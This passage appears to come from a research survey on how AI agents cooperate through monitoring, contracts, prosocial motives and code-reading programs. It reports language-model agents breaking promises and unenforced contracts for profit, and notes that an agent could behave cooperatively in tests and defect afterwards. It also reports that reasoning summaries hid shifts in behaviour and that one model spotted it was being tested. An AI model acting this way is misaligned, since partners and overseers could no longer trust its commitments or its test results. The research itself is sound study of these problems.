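Criado and Such tested this kind of inference in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The table gives the percentage of violations detected and what each detection rate would mean for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent gains 1 by defecting. If the enforcer detects a fraction p of defections, a defector expects to pay p times the fine, so the fine must be above 1/p to deter defection.

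| Corridors with cameras | Violations seen directly | Fine needed | Violations seen or inferred | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 9.1 | 23% | 4.3 |
| 40% | 31% | 3.2 | 52% | 1.9 |
| 60% | 55% | 1.8 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 78% | 1.3 | 95% | 1.1 |

The fine of 1.5 is enough only if the enforcer detects more than two thirds of defections. A larger fine can make up for poor observation, but only if the agents can pay it and the enforcer rarely makes mistakes. If the enforcer catches 80 per cent of defectors but also fines 20 per cent of cooperators, defecting raises the chance of a fine by only 60 percentage points, so the fine has to be above 1.67. Criado and Such avoid this problem by having their monitor report a violation only when it is certain that one occurred.

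Their detection rates are probably too high for agents that want to escape detection, because the simulated robots chose their moves at random. A robot that knew where the cameras were could break the rule elsewhere. Inference also helps less when agents have more possible actions. In tests with randomly generated rules, it raised detection from 53 to 98 per cent with two possible actions, but only from 31 to 39 per cent with 128.

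A monitor with a partial view can confirm that an agent did something, but seldom that it did not. It can therefore establish that an agent has met an obligation or broken a prohibition, but seldom that it has neglected an obligation or obeyed a prohibition. In Cleanup, a contract that fines agents for failing to clean the river would require the enforcer to watch them all the time. A contract that pays agents for the cleaning the enforcer sees would require less monitoring, although some cleaners would go unpaid.

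### What a motive requires of the agents

An intrinsic motive needs no enforcer, but someone has to put it into the agent. Huang and colleagues did this by changing one line of the prompt. An agent's developer or principal can make such a change, but a stranger who must deal with the agent usually cannot.

A principal may not want to make its agent prosocial. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff against any partner, so each principal does better with a selfish agent, whatever the other principal chooses. Yet both principals would do better if both agents were prosocial than if both were selfish. The principals therefore face the same dilemma that prosocial motives were meant to solve for their agents. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, Peysakhovich and Lerer showed that even a selfish principal can gain by deploying a prosocial agent.

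A prosocial agent also has to know what is good for others. Payoff tables supply this information, but real partners may keep their interests private or exaggerate their needs. The interests of other AI systems are particularly hard to determine. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out that it is unclear what language models want, so they inferred preferences from the tasks that models chose. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave up some payment to label data instead of doing more open-ended work such as tutoring, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 preferred a varied mix of tasks. A model that assumed its partner shared its tastes could make a sacrifice that left the partner worse off. A contract requires less knowledge of the partner's interests, because the enforcer only has to set a fine larger than the gain from defecting.

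The motive must also last. A prosocial weight in a reward function stays the same until somebody retrains the agent, whereas an instruction in a prompt works only while it remains in the prompt and the model follows it. Perrault and Wilder found that describing the task or the model's role differently could change cooperative behaviour dramatically. Huang and colleagues suggest embedding concern for others more deeply, by further training or by strengthening the model's internal representation of it.

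### How selfish agents exploit prosocial ones

Suppose a share q of a population is prosocial, the rest are selfish, and agents meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their average payoffs are

prosocial: −q − 3(1 − q) = 2q − 3

selfish: 0 − 2(1 − q) = 2q − 2

Selfish agents earn 1 more than prosocial agents at every value of q. In an entirely selfish population everyone gets −2, and a prosocial agent does better than that only if more than half of the agents are prosocial. If principals copy whichever agents earn most, the prosocial share will shrink.

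Huang and colleagues report that a single defector can cause a larger, prosocial group to collapse, and that the defector gains more than the others when it has no rival exploiters. They do not say how often this happened, but the rules of their fishing simulation show how it could. An agent may request up to 100 tons, and the lake cannot recover if the stock falls below 5. If four prosocial agents take 10 tons each from a stock of 100 and a selfish one takes 56, only 4 tons remain and nobody can fish again. Code that limits every agent to 10 tons would prevent this, whatever the selfish agent's motives.

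Without such a limit, prosocial agents need a way to treat selfish partners differently. Baumann proposes agents that estimate how cooperative their partners are, from the partners' actions or from their own rewards, and gradually match that level. The estimate takes time, so this does not help in a single encounter.

Knowing the partner's disposition in advance would help some prosocial agents, but not all. An agent with a weight above 1 prefers to cooperate even with a known defector. An agent with enough of Hughes and colleagues' "guilt" cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, so it could avoid the −3 if it knew its partner's disposition. Huang and colleagues propose that a community inspect a newcomer's code for a prosocial term before admitting it.

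### Programs that read each other's code

Tennenholtz introduced a formal version of this idea in 2004. Each principal submits a program instead of choosing an action. The program receives the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither principal can gain by submitting a different one. The rules also have to cover programs that never finish. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests counting such a program as a defector.

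The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get −1 each. If one principal submits anything else, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the new program gets −2 at best, so neither principal has a reason to change. However, CliqueBot defects even against a program that behaves the same way but has one extra space in its code.

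Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a more flexible program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It works as follows:

1. Read the other program's source code.
2. Search every possible proof up to a length of k characters for one showing that the other program will cooperate with this one.
3. If the search finds a proof, cooperate. Otherwise defect.

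If the other program always defects, no valid proof of cooperation exists, so DUPOC defects and gets −2 instead of −3. If the other program always cooperates, the proof is easy, so DUPOC cooperates and both get −1. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This result is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and academics what the two copies would do, roughly 95 per cent predicted that both would defect.

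The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. This meets the theorem's condition, so the proof exists. By the same logic, two copies of a program that seems more generous, "cooperate unless proof of defection", prove that they will defect, and do so.

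These programs don't need to care about their partners or face fines from an enforcer, because a program that defects loses its partner's cooperation at once. This suits both selfish and prosocial principals, and it protects cooperators from exploitation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, simulated populations of eight programs in which those with above-average payoffs became more common. Defectors could take over a population of unconditional cooperators, but none of the eight programs earned more against DUPOC than DUPOC itself did. Either all or about 96 per cent of the sampled populations ended in full cooperation, depending on an open question about how long certain proofs must be.

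### Why a neural network is harder to check

DUPOC's search is impractical even for simple programs, because the number of possible proofs multiplies with every extra character of proof length. Critch and colleagues point out that trying a likely proof first could make the search almost instant, but the right proof depends on how the programs are written. Duclaux and colleagues used computer-checked proofs to work out what their programs would do, without running the searches.

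DUPOC also defects against any program whose code is too tangled to analyse, even one that would have cooperated. A language model is an extreme case because its behaviour depends on its prompt and on billions of numerical weights. Two agents could confirm that they have identical weights and prompts, as CliqueBot would, but any fine-tuning or change of instructions would break the match.

A program can respond to another program by running it, without having to understand it. εGroundedFairBot cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. Two such programs may simulate each other many times, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without running a simulation, and all the others copy it. With ε = 0.05, each chain contains 20 programs on average. A partner that always defects exploits εGroundedFairBot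 5 per cent of the time, which lowers εGroundedFairBot's average payoff only from −2 to −2.05. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), this program is easy to implement and works against programs that are hard to interpret. With three players and the same ε, however, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so their number can grow without limit.

A simulation is informative only if the partner behaves the same way in it as in the real interaction. An agent that can tell the two apart could cooperate in every test and defect afterwards. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both agents can change what they do without changing what the other observes, the only stable outcomes without randomisation are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means both defect. Partial information can still help, as cooperation in their experiments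 generally rose when programs learned more about each other.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to read an opponent's code and infer what it will do, instead of searching for a proof. This is more practical, but an agent that relies on a mistaken reading can be exploited. A model's stated reasoning is not dependable either. Perrault and Wilder found that several changes in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour barely showed in the summaries of its reasoning.

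Even a perfect reading of a partner's program is useless if the partner runs a different one. Checking dispositions, like enforcing a contract, therefore requires a trusted third party, in this case to certify which program is running. This job is narrower than a contract enforcer's because it doesn't require watching every action or transferring money.

### Copies, continuations and strangers

Anyone who checks an agent or holds it liable has to know which agent it is. A program can run in several places at once, and its copies can diverge after further training or different conversations. Perrault and Wilder tested how language models treat other models that they might regard as themselves. Each model earned credits in a simulated economy and had to pay 10 credits per round to keep running. It chose between packages that set the work and pay for itself and another model. In the basic version,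 the other model would not learn of the choice.

They sometimes described the other model as the chooser's own "continuation" or a "fork", both meaning a model with an identical record of the conversation so far. In other cases, they described it as having different weights or a different history.

GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for a continuation or a fork as highly as its own. It was often willing to be shut down so that a continuation could receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never so that a fork could. Since only the label differed, Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence of concern for the other model that strategy alone does not explain. Reputation also mattered, since the model gave more when future partners would see its choices. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to almost every partner, and making its choices public had little effect.

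In another version, the models learned that the test would run many times and that their score would be the average credits earned, which made helping copies of themselves a good strategy. Claude Fable 5.1 favoured its copies, but the other two models became more selfish.

The set-up was plainly artificial, and GLM 5.3 referred to a test or simulation in 19 per cent of its responses to the basic version. Perrault and Wilder do not expect the results to predict behaviour elsewhere, but they think developers will give future models steadier dispositions, because an agent that works like a permanent employee needs them.

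Uncertain identity also affects contracts. A fine due next week deters an agent only if the agent treats the paying copy's loss as its own. In the repeated test, GPT-5.6 Sol still put some value on its continuation's credits but none on a fork's, so the same fine might deter it if the paying copy is described as its continuation but not if it is described as a fork. Charging the agent's principal avoids this problem if the agent serves its principal's interests rather than those of the running copy.

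## Whether language-model agents can write and keep their own contracts

An enforcer and a lasting identity are of little use if a contract's terms are poor. Researchers usually choose most of the terms. In Christoffersen and colleagues' study, for example, the agents chose only the size of a payment. When Huang and colleagues let language models draft whole contracts for a fishery, many groups set catch limits that were far too low. Other studies look more closely at whether models can write good terms for themselves and keep to them.

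### A board game that depends on promises

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Tim Wyse and colleagues introduce CT-Bench, a two-player game on a four-by-four board of tiles. Both players start in the top-left corner and try to reach the bottom-right one. To step onto a tile, a player must give up a chip of the same colour. The start and the goal are green, and the other 14 tiles are half red and half blue. One player, Red, starts with 14 red chips, and the other, Blue, starts with 14 blue ones. Each also has two green chips. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that fails to reach it scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, and if both players finish in six, they score the maximum total of 140.

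In the main version, players cannot swap chips. Red can only promise to pay for some of Blue's later moves onto red tiles, usually in return for a similar promise, and either player can refuse to pay when the time comes. There are three types of board:

- on 20 independent boards, each player can finish alone;
- on 20 mutually dependent boards, each needs two chips from the other;
- on 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue cannot.

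Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama Maverick, Llama Scout, Qwen-3-235B and Qwen-3-30B, each playing against a copy of itself. Much stronger models have appeared since, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which played Cleanup without contracts in *OpenSocialJax*. Every player had instructions to be selfish. Before play, the players had up to eight turns to negotiate one of three kinds of contract. The table gives averages over all 80 boards.

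| Contract | What the players agree on | How it takes effect | Share of maximum score | Both players finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 77% | 60% |
| Coded trades | Which tiles each will pay for on the other's behalf | A program takes the chip when the player moves | 89% | 79% |
| Trades in ordinary language | The same | A judge model rereads the negotiation at each move | 75% | 57% |
| Coded points | How many points, up to 20, each will give the other after finishing | A program moves the points at the end | 78% | 62% |

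Only coded trades made much difference. Their benefit came almost entirely from GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-235B and Qwen-3-30B, which had done badly without a contract. The other three models already earned at least 84 per cent of the maximum, and their scores changed by no more than two points.

Coded trades help because they replace promises that players often break. Without a contract, players broke 32 per cent of their promises on average, and rates ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. In a second version of the game, where players swapped chips on the spot and so could not break promises, coded trades raised the average score only from 81 to 84 per cent of the maximum.

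The protection matters most when a player that keeps its promises meets one that does not. In one test on mutually dependent boards, Qwen-3-30B played Red against GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 kept 79 per cent of its promises and Qwen kept 6 per cent. Qwen typically let GPT-4.1 spend resources on Qwen's moves, finished, and then stopped cooperating. Qwen scored 51.5 on average and GPT-4.1 3.2. With coded trades, Qwen scored 65.2 and GPT-4.1 48.5, so even Qwen did better when it could not break its promises.

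### Why ordinary language led to fewer trades

On mutually dependent boards, both players finished 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with coded trades and 46 per cent with trades in ordinary language. Agreements under both kinds of trade contract covered about 2.6 tiles per game, or 1.3 for each player, so the agreed terms do not explain the gap between the two. Each player needs two chips from the other, so most pairs still had to arrange further trades during the game.

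With a coded contract, the players proposed 3.0 further trades per game and accepted 1.4. With an ordinary-language contract, they proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. Players that declined to trade gave the existing contract as their reason 94 per cent of the time when it was in ordinary language and 74 per cent of the time when it was coded. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the contract and overlooked what it left out. A coded contract is a short list of tiles that both players check before accepting, so a missing tile may be easier to notice than in a long conversation, though the experiment did not test this.

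Errors by the judge, Qwen-3-235B, are a less likely cause. It approved 1,155 moves as covered by a contract and was wrong about only three. These three errors do not include moves it may have wrongly refused.

The effect was larger when players could swap chips on the spot. On mutually dependent boards, pairs with an ordinary-language contract earned 64 per cent of the maximum, compared with 93 per cent for pairs without a contract. An incomplete contract can therefore be worse than none if the parties treat it as complete.

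### Who gains from the contract

On asymmetric boards, coded trades raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent and left Red's about the same. Suppose Blue needs one red chip. If Red refuses to help, it takes its own six-move route and scores 70, while Blue scores nothing. If each supplies the chip for one of the other's moves, both score 70, so only Blue gains from the deal. If Blue instead supplies the chips for two of Red's moves, Red scores 75 and Blue scores 65, so both do better than without a deal.

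Red therefore needs to ask for more than it gives. It also has to find a new route through blue tiles, because Blue cannot save it any chips on an all-red route. The models seldom managed both. About half of the coded trade contracts on these boards covered the same number of tiles for each player, and only 6 per cent of games ended with both players scoring more than they could have alone.

Red bargained harder over points, which it could benefit from without a new route. In one negotiation, a GPT-4.1 player first demanded 20 points for its help and settled for 18, with nothing in return. When GPT-4.1 players could see each other's positions and chips, and so judge how much the other needed a deal, Red secured a net 12.9 points on average, compared with 5.1 when this information was hidden. The points contracts hardly raised total scores. They gave Red a reason to help Blue, but the players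 still had to arrange that help during the game.

### Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation

Tewolde and colleagues also let models write their own contracts, but in much simpler games, and compared contracts with other ways to support cooperation. Their contracts attach a payment to each action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a defector might pay its partner 2. Every player proposes a contract, then votes for any proposals it approves of. The proposal with the most votes takes effect only if every player then signs it.

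In mediation, the players propose and vote in the same way, but they choose a mediator, which is a plan that chooses actions for any player that delegates to it, depending on how many players delegate. A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a player that delegates alone. With the payoffs used so far, agent 1 gets the following.

| | Agent 2 delegates | Agent 2 cooperates on its own | Agent 2 defects on its own |
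|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 delegates** | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| **Agent 1 cooperates on its own** | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| **Agent 1 defects on its own** | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Delegating is never worse for agent 1 than defecting, and it is better by 1 if agent 2 also delegates. The agents don't transfer rewards to each other, so mediation can work where payments are impossible. But they have to trust the mediator to follow its plan.

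The other two methods were repetition, in which the same players meet again and remember what happened, and reputation, in which players change partners but can see a new partner's past actions. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played against each other in every combination.

Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods, the agents played two games in which cooperation breaks down less directly. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each choose a number from 2 to 5. If they choose the same number, both receive it. Otherwise, the player who chose the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Each player does best by choosing a number just below the other's, so rational players end up at 2. In the Trust game, one player decides whether to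 invest money with a second player, who decides whether to share the returns.

The table shows average scores, where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means full cooperation.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| **Reputation** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
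| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts had the best average, but nearly all of their lead over mediation came from Public Goods, the only game with three players. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even when that was their best choice. If a mediator cooperates only when all three players delegate, one player who doesn't delegate is enough to make the others defect too. Contracts can fail similarly if one player refuses to sign, but the models signed more reliably than they delegated.

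Reputation worked surprisingly badly. Also showing the models the histories of a partner's earlier partners reduced the average score from 0.32 to 0.23. The models also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

Writing the contract was hardest in the Trust game. Claude's proposals made cooperation stable 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 67 per cent for the other models. One reason may be that the Trust game needs a larger fine. The second player gains 10 by keeping the returns, so a fine has to exceed 10 to deter it, whereas a fine just above 1 is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

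A contract can also leave a cooperative model worse off than no contract. In Public Goods, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes, although its results varied too much for the average to be reliable. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" towards the occasional defector. In the Stag Hunt, contracts were the only method that did not help GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B hunt together consistently. These were the two weakest models, so newer ones would probably have less trouble.

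Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which the models that scored best became more common. Without any of the four methods, the average score fell to 0.02 as defectors displaced the few cooperators. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 0.99. Models that could not use these methods well, especially GPT-4o, lost population share to models that could. This suggests that cooperation can survive competition between selfish principals if the rules reward it. But agents that cooperate with each other may do so at the expense of outsiders, so Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion.

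### Whether agents keep a contract that nobody enforces

In both of these studies, a program or a judge carried out the contracts. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation, ContractSim, in which nothing forces either side to do what it agreed. A customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language, then spend several simulated weeks paying, producing and delivering while prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing.

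Because of these accidents, even an honest supplier may fail to deliver. Sajja and colleagues therefore count a pair of strategies as compliant if

P(the terms are met) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a small permitted chance of failure. They judge a contract by what each side can expect to gain if both comply for as long as the other does. This separates the quality of the terms from the honesty of the parties.

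When little could go wrong, the models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides. In one environment with high uncertainty, only three of nine pairings of models did so, and the models did worse than a simple negotiating program. A standard program of this kind starts with a high target and lowers it as the deadline approaches:

target = minimum + (opening − minimum) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/β))

Here t is the current round, T is the deadline and β sets how quickly the program concedes. With an opening target of 50, a minimum of 10 and β = 1, the program will settle for 30 halfway through the negotiation.

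The models also left out clauses for things that might go wrong, unless the prompt asked for them. A catering contract could state that the price falls in proportion if some of the food spoils. Without such a clause, the supplier may have no way to comply, and neither side knows what it owes. Hart's power company faced the same problem with impure coal, but the parties could not list every impurity in advance. Spoilage and lost deliveries are foreseeable, so these gaps were avoidable.

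The models did even worse at keeping their contracts. Against partners that complied, they broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of runs, depending on the model and setting. They earned more by breaking it, and they kept doing so when the terms became easier to meet, so difficulty does not explain most of the breaches.

Instructions or institutional incentives not to defect reduced breaches to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but the models then earned considerably less. A principal that cares only about profit would have little reason to give such an instruction. A stronger model would not necessarily keep its contracts more often, since it might be better at noticing when a breach is profitable.

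These results look worse than those of Huang and colleagues, whose models usually kept unenforced agreements in one-shot games unless the prompt told them to be selfish. But one of that study's sample prompts told the agents to honour their commitments, and a single choice offers fewer chances to cheat than weeks of payments and deliveries.

### Contracts that one agent issues to another

Some recent contracts for language models set limits on an agent rather than record a bargain. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a report of two agents that got stuck asking each other for clarification, which went unnoticed for eleven days and cost 47,000 dollars. To prevent such accidents, Ye and Tan propose a contract that both describes an agent's task and limits what it may use. The table illustrates the contract's seven parts with an agent that reviews code.

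| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Input (I) | The proposed change to the code |
| Output (O) | A summary, a list of problems and a decision |
| Skills (S) | It may run the code but not make payments |
| Resources (R) | At most 100,000 tokens and 50 calls to outside services |
| Time (T) | At most 30 minutes |
| Success criteria (Φ) | It finds at least 80 per cent of the problems |
| Termination conditions (Ψ) | Its budget runs out, or somebody cancels the job |

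A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which developers measure and charge for a model's work. Once active, the contract ends when the agent fulfils it, exceeds a resource limit, runs out of time, or has its job cancelled.

An agent with a contract can divide the work and issue subcontracts, as in the Contract Net. The subcontractors' budgets must not exceed its own in total. For example, an agent with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 in a common reserve and give 30,000 to each of three workers. If the first worker finishes after using 20,000, its remaining 10,000 return to the reserve, which then holds 20,000.

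In Ye and Tan's system, the issuer sets the terms and the worker, which may not exist until the issuer creates it for the job, receives no payment. At most, workers can request a budget, and a coordinator decides how much they get. This differs from a bargain between equals, in which each side gives something up to get something it wants and either can refuse. The contract is also not designed to give a worker a reason to cooperate. Singh's marketplace could penalise a debtor that broke a commitment, but Ye and Tan point out that a penalty means little to an agent that exists for one task. Their system instead stops the agent and holds the issuer responsible for how it divided the budget.

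This is close to regimentation, but the system can check an agent's token use only after each call to the model finishes. In one of 50 trials with a chain of three research agents, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 before the system stopped it. Ye and Tan report no violations of the budget rule in these trials, but that rule concerns the budgets agents receive, not the tokens they use.

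In another experiment, one agent wrote programs for 70 problems and a second agent tested them. The pair had 50,000 tokens and three attempts per problem with a contract, and unlimited tokens and six attempts without one. The contract cut average use from 34,606 to 3,461 tokens. The pair solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. These experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite.

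Average token use with a contract was far below the limit, so the limit can seldom have mattered. The saving probably came from making fewer attempts, reminding agents about the budget and avoiding a few extremely long runs. The contract therefore controlled token use, as Ye and Tan wanted, but the experiment does not show whether agents with opposed interests would cooperate.

### Agents that write their own laws

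In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gives a group of agents far more control over its rules. Five agents fish in a shared lake for up to 12 rounds. The fish they leave double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round. If it catches less, it uses its savings, and if these run out, it starves and leaves the game.

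After fishing, the agents discuss what to do, and each can propose a law written as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents or expel a member. The system tests each proposal on a copy of the game, returns any errors for correction and shows the agents what the law would do. If a majority votes for a law, it runs automatically in every later round.

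Rehm tested eight models, two from each of four developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4, the 122B and Flash versions of Qwen 3.5, and Mistral's Large 3 and Small 4. In a lake that could sustain a catch of 50 per round, more than the 35 that five agents need, groups with laws reached the end without anyone starving in 75.0 per cent of runs, compared with 52.5 per cent for groups that could only talk. The improvement is uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons.

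Laws did not clearly help when fish were scarce. In the harshest setting, the lake's capacity fell until it could sustain a catch of only 28, enough for four agents. Groups with laws avoided starvation in 2.5 per cent of runs, compared with none for groups without laws.

The agents often proposed laws to expel members but rarely passed them. Across all three settings, when the preview named the agents that would have to leave, only 1.6 per cent of these proposals passed. Some of the refusals were probably sensible, because in the harshest setting most such proposals would have expelled at least two agents at once, although the lake could still feed four.

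To find out what decided the votes, Rehm took one law from a run and changed when its expulsion would happen. When the law expelled an agent immediately and the preview named that agent, 8 per cent of votes were in favour. When the expulsion came in a later round, so that the preview showed no effect yet, 55 per cent were. Two thirds of voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so most understood that the law would expel somebody. Showing them the full program did not eliminate the difference.

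An agent's approval of a contract or law may therefore be poor evidence of whether it accepts the consequences. Adding a sentence to the prompt also changed how agents voted. In the harshest setting, they accepted their own expulsion 34 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent when the added sentence described a duty to the community and 2.5 per cent when it told them to put themselves first.

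In the harshest setting, letting the models reason at greater length raised the share of runs without starvation to 27.5 per cent, and so did giving the group a reserve of 100 units that it could share out only by passing a law. Longer reasoning led the models to pass more laws, including expulsions, and all the successful groups in that condition had expelled members. Nearly all the successful groups with a reserve kept all five members. The quality of the agents' laws therefore depended partly on whether they had any good options to choose from.

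A majority can also impose a law on agents that voted against it, even a law that expels one of them. Under Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts, that agent could have refused to sign.

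## How much autonomy each approach costs

An agent that can veto a contract may still give up other freedoms by signing it. We can compare the approaches by whether an agent can refuse to join, choose its actions after joining, leave, and keep its own goals.

| | Can it refuse to join? | Can it choose its actions afterwards? | Can it leave? | Does it keep its own goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward-transfer contract** | Yes | Yes, but some actions now cost more | No | Yes, if reward is only a means to its goals |
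| **Leveled commitment** | Yes | It does the job or pays to leave | Yes, for a penalty | Yes |
| **Regimented rule** | Only by staying out of the system | Only among permitted actions | Only by leaving the system | Yes |
| **Built-in prosociality** | No | Yes | No | The designer chooses part of them |

Sandholm and Lesser's leveled commitments give an agent the most freedom but its partner the least certainty. In their example of a customer and a supplier, one side or the other backs out of the contract 39 per cent of the time. Regimentation gives the partner the most certainty but leaves the agent the least freedom.

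An agent can also agree to have its actions restricted. In the alliance contracts that Hughes and colleagues tested, each player chose whether to sign, but once both had signed, they could take only the actions they had promised. Christoffersen and colleagues call their contracts a "soft commitment" because the contracts change only what each action earns. The size of the payments determines how soft the commitment is.

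### Whether a signature is enough

People usually argue that contracts respect autonomy because agents sign them voluntarily and because contracts don't change the agents' goals. The first reason is weak if refusing to sign would be ruinous.

The traffic simulation that Christoffersen and colleagues used shows why. An ambulance approaches a point where two lanes merge, behind slower cars. It loses 100 points for every step it spends on the road, while a car loses only 1. Suppose there is only one car, and it could save the ambulance ten steps by waiting for ten steps. The car would lose 10 points and the ambulance would avoid losing 1,000, so both gain if the ambulance transfers anything between 10 and 1,000 points to the car.

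In the experiments the ambulance made the offer, so in this example it would need to pay only slightly more than 10. If the car made the offer, it could demand almost 1,000. The ambulance would still sign, because it would lose the full 1,000 if it refused. Its signature is therefore no evidence that it had a reasonable alternative.

A veto guarantees an agent only what it would get without a contract, so it offers little protection when that outcome is poor. An unscrupulous proposer might even make refusal worse for the other agent before making its offer, for example by blocking the road. This cannot happen in the model, because the game begins with the offer, but it could happen between agents that meet repeatedly. Christoffersen and colleagues describe a related problem with several proposers, in which an agent may use one contract to improve what it would get by rejecting the next.

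They suggest that designers who care about fairness limit the size of transfers, although this may reduce welfare. In the ambulance example, a limit of 200 would leave the ambulance at least 800 better off than without a contract, and the car could still gain up to 190. A limit of 5 would prevent the deal, because the car would lose 10 by waiting. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how much each side would lose by cooperating.

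### Whether a contract leaves goals alone

The second part of the argument is strongest when a contract transfers money. If a firm's agent has the goal of earning money for its owner, a fine changes which actions earn the most but doesn't change that goal.

The claim that a contract leaves an agent's goals alone is less convincing for a reinforcement learner, whose objective is its reward. The contract adds a transfer to that reward, and the agent learns to maximise the new total. A designer could produce the same behaviour by writing the transfer into the reward function. The contract differs in that the agent accepted the change and the change ends with the contract. The claim therefore depends on the agent's consent, which means little if refusing would be ruinous.

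In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) contrast voluntary transfers of reward with intrinsic motives, which they say a self-interested agent may have no rational reason to adopt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a selfish agent that made itself prosocial would gain only if its partner did the same. Two selfish agents would therefore need something like a binding contract before either could safely agree to become prosocial.

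### Whether a prosocial agent acts from its own goals

Defenders of built-in motives can reply that an agent does not usually choose its motives, since the designer sets them before it exists. Once running, a prosocial agent helps because it wants to, and nobody has to fine it or block its other options. Such an agent can be fully autonomous under Luck and colleagues' definition of autonomy.

The fact that a designer chose an agent's cooperative motives does not show that contracts preserve more autonomy than intrinsic motives do, because a designer also chose the selfish agent's motives. If that were enough to remove autonomy, a selfish agent that signs a contract would have none either, since it signs in pursuit of an objective that someone else gave it.

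A better objection is that a designer can leave an agent with almost no concerns of its own. The prosocial weight λ never makes an agent care more about its partner than about itself, but in Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula α can be as high as 1, and an agent with α = 1 cares only about its partner. Its goals are still its own in the sense that its program contains no one else's, but it has no interest of its own to protect.

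The two approaches also differ in what happens after a mistake. If a contract turns out badly, the agent can refuse the next one. A prosocial agent that keeps losing to selfish partners has no reason to want a different motive if it values their gains enough, so someone else has to notice the problem and retrain it.

### How much of its own reward an agent can keep

Willis and colleagues measure how far agents have to depart from self-interest to cooperate. They use reward exchange, the sharing method that *SocialJax* also includes. If each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward, agent i receives

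rᵢ′ = s rᵢ + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) Σⱼ rⱼ

where j runs over the other agents. The symmetrical self-interest level is the largest share the agents can keep while cooperation remains every agent's best choice, whatever the others do.

In the shared Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 and its partner gains 2. After the exchange, cooperating costs the agent only s and brings it 2(1 − s) from its partner's gain. The two are equal when s is 2/3. An agent can therefore keep up to two thirds of its reward, though at exactly two thirds it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If both keep 60 per cent, the payoffs become:

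| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.8, −1.2 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −1.2, −1.8 | −2, −2 |

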